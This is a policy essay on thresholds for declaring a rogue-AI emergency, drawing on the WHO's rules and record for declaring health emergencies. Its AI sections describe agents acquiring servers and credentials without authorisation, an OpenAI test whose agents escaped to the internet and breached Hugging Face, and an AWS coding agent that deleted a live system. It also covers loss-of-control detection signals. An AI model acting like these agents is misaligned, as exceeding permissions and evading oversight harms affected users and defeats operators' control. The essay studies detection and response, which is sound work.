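# When to Declare a Rogue AI Emergency: Thresholds, Evidence and the Cost of Waiting

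## What does declaring an emergency do, and why is its timing hard?

An emergency declaration is a formal decision by an authorized body that an event is serious enough to unlock powers, money or coordination that ordinary procedure does not allow. Governments declare emergencies over floods and epidemics, and the World Health Organization (WHO) can formally declare an international emergency over an outbreak. There is still no agreed threshold for declaring an emergency over an artificial intelligence (AI) system outside human control.

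Suppose that on a Friday, within a few hours of one another, three cloud providers notice AI agents renting servers, collecting login credentials and copying files between accounts. These agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and no customer admits to starting them. Officials can press the providers to cut off the accounts at once, which risks taking down services that lawful customers run on the same machines. Or they can spend the weekend finding out whose agents these are while the agents keep working.

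Policymakers have begun to rehearse these choices. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis.

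### Reporting, rating, declaring and using powers

"Raising the alarm" can mean any of four acts, and they commit people to very different things.

Reporting an incident means telling another body what has happened. The reporter has to give an account of the facts so far, and often correct it later, but the report does not oblige anyone to respond. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported a July break-in to law enforcement. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data.

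Rating severity means judging where an event falls on a scale, so that others can compare it with past cases. In some systems, such as national cyber scales, the rating also determines who must coordinate the response. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has proposed five levels for loss of control over AI. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the scale, explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the event. A minister would know from a level 4 rating how serious the event is, but the rating would not give her the power to order a cloud provider to disconnect anyone.

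Declaring an emergency changes what officials may lawfully do, what they may spend, or what other bodies expect of them. It also publicly commits whoever declares it to defending the decision and eventually ending the emergency. Calling something an emergency does not by itself have these effects. On 2 December 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. He was arguing for legislation, and his speech had none of these effects because a single senator has no authority to declare an emergency.

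Declaring an emergency and using emergency powers are separate decisions. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency must also specify which statutory powers the government will use, so a declaration can stand for some time with few of the available powers in use. The powers proposed for AI vary greatly in severity, so the effect of a declaration depends on which ones it makes available. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts measures against a hostile AI system into three classes. The mildest class includes monitoring systems more closely and isolating particular ones. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. The most severe class extends to shutting down power and production, where catastrophic collateral damage is accepted to prevent something worse.

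Gruetzemacher also separates measures that someone must authorise at the time from "circuit-breakers", automatic interventions installed in advance, like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market. Engineers and regulators make the hard judgement about a circuit-breaker earlier, when they choose its setting. He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise. He prefers deliberate escalation against an AI system that adapts to the response, with officials checking the facts as they go. A formal declaration matters most in that second case.

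### Triggers, thresholds and two kinds of delay

A rule for declaring an emergency needs a trigger, which is an observable condition that obliges someone to report, escalate or declare. In the cloud case, the trigger might be agents running on accounts that no customer acknowledges. The threshold is how severe or probable the emergency must be for the trigger to take effect, such as agents running on three providers rather than one. The evidence standard is how sure the decision-maker must be before acting, from reasonable suspicion to confirmation.

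A rule for declaring an emergency can combine a high threshold with a low evidence standard, or the reverse. A government might reserve declarations for grave events, such as agents spreading across several countries, but act on a reasonable suspicion that one is under way. Or it might allow a declaration for a minor event, but require forensic proof that the event happened.

A false alarm is a declaration for an event that turns out not to have warranted one. A miss is a failure to declare in time, or at all, when the event did warrant it. Both are judged in hindsight, so an official who declares on good evidence and proves wrong has still raised a false alarm. With the same information, a lower threshold or a looser evidence standard reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only better information can reduce both.

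AI policy in general faces a slower version of the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls it the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. One way to avoid waiting too long is a pre-harm trigger, which the dangerous event itself sets off before anyone has confirmed injury or damage. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, another IST author, defends this kind of foresight for domains "where waiting for harm to materialize is too costly".

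Delay also has separate parts, which need different remedies. Detection lag is the time from the start of an event until someone first recognizes that something is wrong. Decision lag is the time from then until the formal decision to escalate or declare an emergency. If the agents in the cloud case began copying files on Tuesday, an engineer noticed on Friday and a minister declared an emergency on Sunday, the detection lag was three days and the decision lag was two.

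A better threshold could have shortened the two days after detection but not the three days before it, because a threshold can only be applied to what somebody has already noticed. On Wednesday, nobody was in a position to apply one. Shortening the detection lag takes logs, monitoring tools and people who read them. A strict reporting duty may speed up detection, but only indirectly, by pushing a company to buy such tools.

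OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how long a response can be delayed after someone notices a problem. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the company's test agents on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, and OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A rule that halted any test whose agents reached the internet without permission would have taken the decision away from on-call staff, though it would presumably also have halted some harmless tests.

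Detection may still be the harder part. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rate unexpected external connections, or copies of a system spreading across infrastructure, as highly valuable evidence, but rate the feasibility of spotting them as low from public sources and high for a monitor with regulatory access. Many of the most useful records, such as a developer's internal logs, are private, and Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

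Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more pessimistic about the worst cases, in which the incident may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from. No threshold helps with an event that nobody notices. Gradual change is a different problem, because detection lag has to be measured from the moment the event began. Tkeshelashvili thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which people lose control so slowly that they don't notice until it is too late. An official would struggle to name a starting date in that scenario.

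### What counts as rogue AI and as loss of control

For the purpose of declaring an emergency, a rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any other person. If criminals steal a model and direct it against a bank, the model is not rogue, even though its developer has lost control of it, because the criminals control it. The event is a crime with human suspects.

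Bengio and colleagues give the strictest definition of loss of control in wide use. They apply the term to scenarios where one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. They distinguish these scenarios from present-day cases of AI systems behaving in unintended ways. They also report that experts disagree deeply. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

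Gruetzemacher adopts this definition because it covers only catastrophes, and he builds on the distinction it ends with. Governments need a response plan for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, but only preparation beforehand can help if regaining control would be impossible.

The definition of loss of control is awkward as a trigger, however, because half of it concerns how hard recovery will be, and nobody can be sure of that before trying to recover. An official who waited for proof that the definition had been met would be waiting for containment to fail. Rogue behaviour is a better trigger because it is easier to observe early. The declaration should help to prevent or end loss of control.

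Other definitions are broader. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* covers any system that departs from its authorised constraints so far that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control through disruption caused by AI, even if no AI system gains control.

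*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) replaces the single threshold with degrees, measured along two axes: how many people an event affects and how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. The mildest degree, a "deviation", is low on both. The press can use "rogue" even more broadly. In the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) writes that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task, a definition that would cover many software faults.

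Whether an event counts as a loss of control can depend on the definition used. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the July break-in and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own computers as "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Bengio and colleagues' definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly. Two officials who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether to declare an emergency.

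### Why early signs are ambiguous

Even if the definitions were settled, the evidence would be just as unclear. The agents on the three clouds might belong to a human attacker, have strayed from a faulty test, or be a lawful customer's agents doing more than their owner expected. Any of these could produce the same rented servers, borrowed credentials and faster-than-human pace.

An attack's speed is weak evidence that a rogue AI is behind it, because people can also use AI to carry out attacks. Veiga recounts that in 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Bollinger and colleagues give continuous, machine-paced activity the lowest value of their twelve traces because it is easy to mimic.

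A faulty test can look just like an attack to its victim. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, but that it did not know which model powered the agents. It described and responded to the incident as an attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had come from its own evaluation. OpenAI had itself been slow to learn this. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the company discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that they no longer worked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the intruder's moves were familiar and that only the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", were new.

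Authorised agents can do damage that resembles sabotage. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, decided that deleting and rebuilding the live system was the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues, who describe the case, think the agent worked as designed. It is just as easy to mistake a real loss of control for a malfunction, and Tkeshelashvili warns that people often dismiss early signs of it in working products as "glitches".

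Some traces are better than others at distinguishing an AI agent from a human attacker. The practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered an agent's output the most reliable behavioural sign, and one of the signals they endorsed was a mismatch between great skill and a trivial goal. In retrospect, the July intruder fits that description. It broke into Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, but *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed to concern cybersecurity test problems. A human thief with such access would probably have taken more. This is a reason to suspect an AI agent, but it falls well short of confirmation because a patient human spy might also take little.

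Officials can take some steps before they resolve the ambiguity. Hugging Face, for example, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines without knowing who or what had broken in. These were no-regret measures, steps worth taking whichever explanation proves true. With heavier powers, however, the right response depends on the cause. Schneier expects that the same intrusion would have been an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. Police deal with criminals, diplomats and the armed forces deal with hostile states, and a developer has the first responsibility for stopping its own faulty test, but no agency is obviously responsible for an AI system that answers to nobody.

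The officials dealing with unexplained agents on three clouds therefore need to know, before the weekend begins, how much evidence that an AI system is acting outside human control should be enough to declare an emergency. They also need to know who has the authority to decide when there is enough.

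## How does the WHO decide that an outbreak is an international emergency?

Governments have already agreed on who declares an international emergency over a disease outbreak and by what test. The rules are in the International Health Regulations (IHR), which governments overhauled in 2005 after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The Regulations legally bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, and cover chemical and radiological events as well as infections. An emergency declared under them is called a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

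The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 17 May 2026 over an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. Normally, a state first decides whether an event is worrying enough to notify the WHO, and the Director-General then decides whether it is an emergency. Governments then choose their own responses.

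### When a state must notify the WHO

Clinics and local health offices are usually the first to notice unusual illness or death, and they report it upwards. National authorities must be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours. If they conclude that the event may be a PHEIC, Article 6 gives them 24 hours to notify the WHO through a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any time. A state may therefore take up to three days to notify the WHO after an urgent report reaches the national level. These limits can shorten only the decision lag.

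Annex 2 of the Regulations is a flow chart that states use to decide which events to report to the WHO. The WHO's 2024 text requires a state to report even one case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild-type virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), and human influenza of a new subtype. The drafters judged in advance that any such case would be unusual and potentially serious, so an official needs only a diagnosis to know that it must be reported. Rules for AI incidents could likewise list types of incident that must always be reported.

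For a longer list of diseases, a state must always work through four questions to decide whether to notify the WHO. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* lists cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, plus diseases of special national or regional concern. The same questions apply to any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which would have described the first reports of COVID-19.

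The four questions come with guidance on what counts as a yes:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious? It is if there are many cases or deaths for that place and time, if the event could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? An unknown cause would qualify, as would symptoms that are more severe than doctors expect.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? Signs include a link to similar events abroad, or local spread from a patient who recently travelled between countries.
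4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? The answer is yes if similar events led to restrictions in the past, or if foreign officials or international media have started asking for information.

A state that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the WHO. Otherwise the WHO's flow chart allows it to hold off and reassess when it learns more, although Article 8 encourages it to keep the WHO informed in the meantime. Oddly, the fourth question means that an unusual event can become notifiable because foreign journalists are asking about it.

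In the Bundibugyo epidemic, an official could have answered yes to two of the questions in Annex 2 without knowing how many people the virus had infected. Health workers had died, which the guidance treats as a sign of serious impact, and infected people had travelled from the DRC to Uganda, which pointed to international spread. Annex 2 can even be triggered before any harm occurs, because the guidance allows a yes on seriousness "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". A leak of an unfamiliar and dangerous substance, for example, could justify a yes to the first two questions before anyone fell ill.

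The questions leave a lot to judgement, since they don't set a number of deaths at which an event counts as "serious". *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested how well the questions work. An investigator applied them to 175 past events, using only the information available when each event happened. Three experts then judged with hindsight that 46 of the events had been of international concern.

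The investigator would have notified the WHO of 44 of those 46 events, but also of 80 of the 129 events that the experts considered to be of no international concern. Just over a third of the notifications would therefore have been about a real international problem. Seriousness was the hardest question to answer at the time. The investigator agreed with the experts on it in 49.7% of cases, no better than a coin toss, compared with 96% for travel and trade restrictions.

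The experts judged each event in retrospect against the same four criteria, so the study measures how well an official can predict their judgments, not whether the criteria are the right ones. Edelstein and colleagues also note that the investigator applied the criteria mechanically, whereas real officials would leave out many minor events before reaching the flow chart. They think the unnecessary notifications are acceptable as long as the total number stays low, because missing a dangerous outbreak would be far worse.

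Confidentiality also limits the harm done by notifying the WHO unnecessarily. The WHO generally may not pass a state's notification on to all other states until it has declared a PHEIC, confirmed international spread or found some other urgent reason. An unnecessary notification therefore takes up officials' time, but should not by itself lead other states to close their borders. This makes it reasonable to set a loose threshold for notifying the WHO and leave the harder judgement to the Director-General.

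A state can't prevent that judgement by staying silent. Under Articles 9 and 10 the WHO may act on reports from other sources, and a state must reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks it to verify one. If the state then refuses help in assessing the event and the risk is grave enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states.

### How the Director-General decides

Article 12 gives the decision to the Director-General. If he believes that a PHEIC is under way, he must consult the government of the affected state. If they agree that it is one, he asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend to governments. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, he asks the committee whether the event is a PHEIC, and then makes the final decision himself, even if the government still objects.

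The Director-General chooses the experts on the Emergency Committee for each event, mainly from a standing roster. At least one should be nominated by the affected state, which may present its views to the committee but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The committee's advice does not bind the Director-General, but he must send its views to all states along with his decision, so they would know if he had overruled it.

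To qualify as a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), an event must be extraordinary, pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

The Regulations do not define "extraordinary", and this element gives the Director-General the most freedom. He has to compare the outbreak with what is normal for that disease and place, and he can also consider circumstances such as a war or the lack of a vaccine.

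The criterion of risk to other states is a little more precise, because the Regulations define a public health risk as a "likelihood" of an event that may harm people's health. They set no minimum likelihood. The Director-General can declare a PHEIC based on a forecast, before a disease has crossed a border.

The need for a coordinated response is the easiest element to satisfy, because the event only has to "potentially" require one. This element might still rule out an outbreak that one country was clearly containing by itself.

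The Regulations describe the threshold for a PHEIC in general terms and set no standard for how sure the Director-General must be that it has been met. Article 12 requires him to consider information from the affected state, the Annex 2 questions, the committee's advice, the available scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic, but it does not specify how to weigh them. He can therefore act early, though two people in his position could reach opposite decisions from the same facts without either of them breaking the rules.

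### The pandemic emergency

Since 19 September 2025 there has been a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. Whenever the Director-General declares a PHEIC, he must also decide whether it meets this stricter definition. A communicable disease has to be the cause, which excludes a chemical leak, and four conditions have to hold together:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
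- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The new tier has a much higher threshold than a PHEIC, but the Director-General does not have to wait for the damage. He could declare a pandemic emergency while hospitals were still coping if he judged that they were at high risk of being overwhelmed. Again, he decides how high a "high risk" must be.

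During the negotiations, states rejected a lower tier called an "early action alert", for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still warranted WHO recommendations. The Director-General therefore has no formal way to issue a milder alert about an outbreak that worries him but does not yet meet the definition of a PHEIC.

Not all states have accepted the higher tier. In the spring of 2026 the amended Regulations applied to 182 of the 196 states parties, according to the WHO, and the United States was among those that had rejected the amendments. The legal position of those states would be unclear if the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency.

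### What a declaration obliges states to do

Neither kind of declaration allows the WHO to give orders. Once the Director-General declares a PHEIC, he must issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless he extends them. States do have binding duties, such as reporting events and maintaining surveillance, but these apply whether or not there is an emergency.

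A government may also go further than the WHO recommends. If it refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must inform the WHO within 48 hours of introducing the measure and explain the health reasons, unless a WHO recommendation already covers it. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot overrule it. The 2024 amendments created a committee of states to support implementation, but it cannot impose penalties.

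Once it declares a PHEIC, the WHO can share more widely what the affected state told it in confidence, and it must work to remove barriers to vaccines, tests and other health products. These powers and duties apply to any PHEIC, so declaring a pandemic emergency adds little to them, and its main effect under the Regulations is to warn governments that they face something worse.

Compulsory powers come from national law, and the WHO can urge governments to use them. In its recommendations of 22 May 2026, the WHO advised the DRC and Uganda to declare health emergencies under their own laws, as appropriate (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). It also advised them to screen departing travellers and to prevent patients and their contacts from travelling abroad, except for medical evacuation.

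The WHO recommended that neighbouring countries treat one suspected case, one contact of a case, or a cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency, including by formally declaring one. Tedros had far more evidence than that before he declared the PHEIC. The difference makes sense because a suspected case is more likely to be real when a neighbouring country has a known epidemic.

The WHO advised other governments not to suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers from the affected countries. It had warned on 17 May that border closures push people towards unmonitored crossings and can hamper the response. Governments were free to ignore this advice. Uganda followed the WHO's suggestion to consider postponing mass gatherings and put off its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

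### The declaration of 17 May 2026

Tedros declared the PHEIC early on a Sunday, the day after Uganda reported its second confirmed case. He had consulted both countries' health ministers, but no Emergency Committee had met. In remarks published three days later, he said that no Director-General had declared a PHEIC before a committee met, and that he had done so because urgent action was needed (WHO, 2026). The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reports that he told the World Health Assembly he was concerned about the "scale and speed of the epidemic".

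Tedros relied on the second paragraph of Article 12, which requires him to seek the committee's views on recommendations once he and the affected states agree that there is an emergency. The fourth paragraph is harder to reconcile with this reading, because it includes the committee's advice among the things he must consider when deciding whether an event is a PHEIC. Tedros maintained that he had complied with Article 12. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that there was an emergency, so declaring it before the meeting saved about two days.

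His reasons, given in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), follow the definition of a PHEIC. To show that the event was extraordinary, he first cited figures for Ituri, a province in the north-eastern DRC. As of 16 May, Ituri had 8 laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths across at least three health zones. At least four health workers had died with symptoms suggesting a viral haemorrhagic fever, which raised the possibility that the disease was spreading inside clinics. The Bundibugyo virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, and conflict and frequent travel in the region made the disease harder to contain.

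International spread was easier to show. Uganda had confirmed two cases, one of them fatal, in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May. Both patients had travelled from the DRC.

Tedros declared an international emergency with only eight confirmed cases in Ituri. The WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people the virus had infected and how far it had spread. Tedros treated this uncertainty as a reason to act rather than wait for more tests, because the available signs suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed cases showed.

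One of these signs was that 8 of the first 13 samples, or 62%, had tested positive. If most of the suspected patients had had malaria or some other fever, more of the samples would probably have been negative. The high rate suggested that many of the untested patients had the virus too. The sample was small, and health workers may have chosen the patients who worried them most, so the rate for the whole group could easily have been lower. But even if only a third of the 246 suspected patients had the virus, there would have been about 80 cases, ten times the confirmed number.

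The two Kampala cases also suggested that the outbreak was large. Uganda confirmed them within 24 hours of each other, in travellers with no apparent link. If the virus had infected only a handful of people in the DRC, two of them would have been very unlikely to turn up separately in another country's capital. Reports of suspected cases were also rising, and clusters of people were dying across Ituri. None of these signs could establish the size of the outbreak, but all of them together would have been hard to explain if it had been small.

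Uncertainty also helped to meet the last part of the definition. Tedros argued that countries needed to coordinate partly "to understand the extent of the outbreak". He was therefore using the declaration to get some of the information that a more cautious official would have wanted first.

Events soon supported his inference. By 20 May the DRC had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones. Symptoms of Ebola disease usually take days or weeks to appear, so most of these people had probably caught the virus before the declaration. By mid-November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

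Tedros did not declare a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed with that decision too. He did not go through the four conditions one by one in his statement. It would probably have been hard to show that the outbreak met them, because the WHO rated the risk as high within the affected countries and their region but low globally.

The evidence in the WHO's statement originally included a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital of the DRC, in someone who had returned from Ituri. A confirmatory test by the DRC's national biomedical research institute came back negative. The WHO corrected the statement the same day but did not withdraw the declaration.

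Keeping it was reasonable, because very little depended on the Kinshasa case. That case would have shown that the virus had reached another large city, but it was not direct evidence of international spread, because the outbreak was already under way in that country. A mistake about the two Kampala cases would have been much more damaging. Without them the WHO would have had no confirmed cross-border spread, and Tedros would have had to rely on the danger to neighbouring countries. The Regulations would still have allowed him to declare a PHEIC on that basis, but the decision would have been harder to defend.

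## Has the WHO declared too early or too late?

Tedros declared the Bundibugyo emergency twelve days after the WHO first heard of the outbreak. In five earlier outbreaks, the same interval ranged from a week to almost a year. Critics have accused the WHO both of overreacting and of waiting too long.

| Outbreak | WHO first alerted | PHEIC declared | Days | Emergency Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
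| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | For, at its first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | For, at its first meeting |
| Ebola, Kivu and Ituri | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against at three meetings, then for |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided on 22–23 January, then for |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Against in June, no consensus in July |
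| Bundibugyo virus disease | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | For, two days after the declaration |

These intervals are not strictly comparable, because the first alert contained much more information in some cases than in others. In April 2009, the United States notified the WHO of laboratory-confirmed infections with a new influenza virus. The alert of May 2026 concerned an unknown illness with high mortality, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), and a laboratory identified the virus ten days later. The count for COVID-19 starts when WHO staff spotted a public notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, three days before China's government answered their questions about it.

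The committees' reasons have varied as much as their speed. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* analyses 101 committee statements from 2009 to 2023 and finds that the committees applied the criteria inconsistently. In 2016 a committee cited "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason to declare an emergency over the Zika virus. The committee on MERS, a coronavirus disease, advised against a declaration partly because nobody had established that people were infecting one another. The COVID-19 committee knew they were, but at first it also did not advise a declaration. The committees may have reasoned more consistently than this suggests, since some statements were too short to explain much, including one on H1N1 of only 217 words.

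### Was H1N1 a false alarm?

When the committee met on 25 April 2009, laboratories had confirmed the new influenza virus in Mexico and the United States, and Mexico City had reported hundreds of cases of pneumonia and dozens of deaths. Nobody knew how many of those patients had the virus or how dangerous it was. The committee acknowledged these gaps but advised Margaret Chan, then Director-General, to declare a PHEIC, and she did so the same day.

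Most infections turned out to be mild, and many governments ended up with vaccine they did not need. In a June 2010 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Paul Flynn, a British MP, accused the WHO of causing an unjustified scare. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported the same month that experts who had helped write the WHO's guidance on pandemic influenza had also done paid work for drug companies. Chan replied that commercial interests had played no part in her decisions.

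Governments had already commissioned an independent review of the response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician. It reported in 2011 and found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret during the pandemic and for failing to describe the severity of the disease consistently. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

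The critics were mostly attacking a later decision. On 11 June 2009 the WHO moved to phase 6, the top of a separate pandemic scale that it has since dropped, and some governments' vaccine contracts took effect at that point. The scale measured how far a virus had spread, but the public understandably took "pandemic" to mean the disease was also severe. The charge is much weaker against the April declaration, which depended on the risk of international spread, since the virus went on to reach most countries.

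Even the claim that H1N1 was mild needs some qualification. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012, Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year.

### West Africa and Kivu

The delay in West Africa came before the committee met, because Chan did not convene it until August 2014. Guinea had notified the WHO of Ebola in March. By late June there were more than 500 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was publicly warning that the epidemic was out of control. At its first meeting, on 6 and 7 August, the committee considered more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths, and unanimously advised a declaration.

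Senior WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency in early June but worried about antagonising the affected countries, according to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in July 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. The WHO's leaders had by then conceded that their initial response was slow and that they had not alerted the world forcefully enough. The panel also recommended an intermediate level of alert, which states rejected again when negotiating the 2024 amendments.

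Four years later, Ebola broke out in the Congolese provinces of North Kivu and Ituri. This time the WHO convened a committee within three months, and the committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting there had been more than 2,000 cases, and infected people had crossed into Uganda. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and had spread internationally, but it still advised against a declaration because it did not think formal recommendations would improve the response. Its acting chair also feared that a declaration would do harm, mainly by provoking restrictions on travel and trade.

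The committee was therefore considering whether a declaration would be useful, as well as whether the outbreak met the definition of a PHEIC. Usefulness is a sensible question for anyone with emergency powers, but it is not part of the definition. The closest criterion is that the event may require a coordinated international response, which does not cover the effects of the announcement itself. A government that read about the refusal could easily have underestimated how dangerous the experts thought the outbreak was.

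The committee changed its advice and supported a declaration in July 2019, after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of two million people on the border with Rwanda. Its members also wanted the world "to take notice and redouble our efforts". *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* points out that a lack of global attention is not one of the criteria either. The committee's view of how useful a declaration would be had counted against one in June and in favour of one in July.

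### COVID-19 and mpox

The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Laboratories had confirmed fewer than 600 cases, about ten of them outside China, and the Chinese authorities had just closed off Wuhan. The members were almost evenly divided on whether to declare a PHEIC. Those against thought it was too early because there were so few cases abroad, and some complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of a PHEIC, which offered them no milder alert. The committee agreed to meet again within days.

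Tedros could have declared an emergency despite the split, but he waited. By 30 January, confirmed cases had increased about thirteenfold in a week to about 7,800, although part of the increase came from more testing. More than 80 of those cases were in 18 countries outside China, and the virus had spread from person to person in at least three of those countries. The committee now advised a declaration, and Tedros made one.

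The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed these events at the request of the WHO's member states. In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), it concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It blamed the Regulations as much as the people applying them, because the rules encouraged caution and confidentiality when a fast-moving respiratory virus required early, precautionary action. Tedros has often defended the timing, noting that there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China when he declared the emergency. He argues that this left other governments time to act.

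In 2022 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was less willing to wait for agreement than he had been two years earlier. In June the mpox committee considered about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. The disease was spreading in places that had never had an outbreak, mostly among men who have sex with men, but few patients needed hospital care. The committee advised against a declaration. When it met again on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five people had died.

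Nine members now opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents stressed that the disease was rarely severe and had largely stayed within one group, whose members might suffer stigma if the WHO declared an emergency. Supporters thought there was still a chance to stop the virus from establishing itself in new countries. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, becoming the first Director-General to do so without the committee's backing. In 2026 he went further and declared an emergency before any committee had met.

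### Do declarations change what governments do?

An earlier declaration helps only if people act on it. After the COVID-19 declaration, dozens of governments quickly restricted travel, against the WHO's advice. From 2 February, for example, the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. Most governments did far less to prepare for outbreaks at home. The Independent Panel found that many countries preferred to wait and see, and it called February 2020 a lost month.

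Many governments introduced strict measures only around 11 March, when Tedros first described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time, but it may have frightened governments more than the formal declaration had. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis in northern Italy, where hospitals were running out of beds that week. Ministers elsewhere could see that the same might happen in their own countries.

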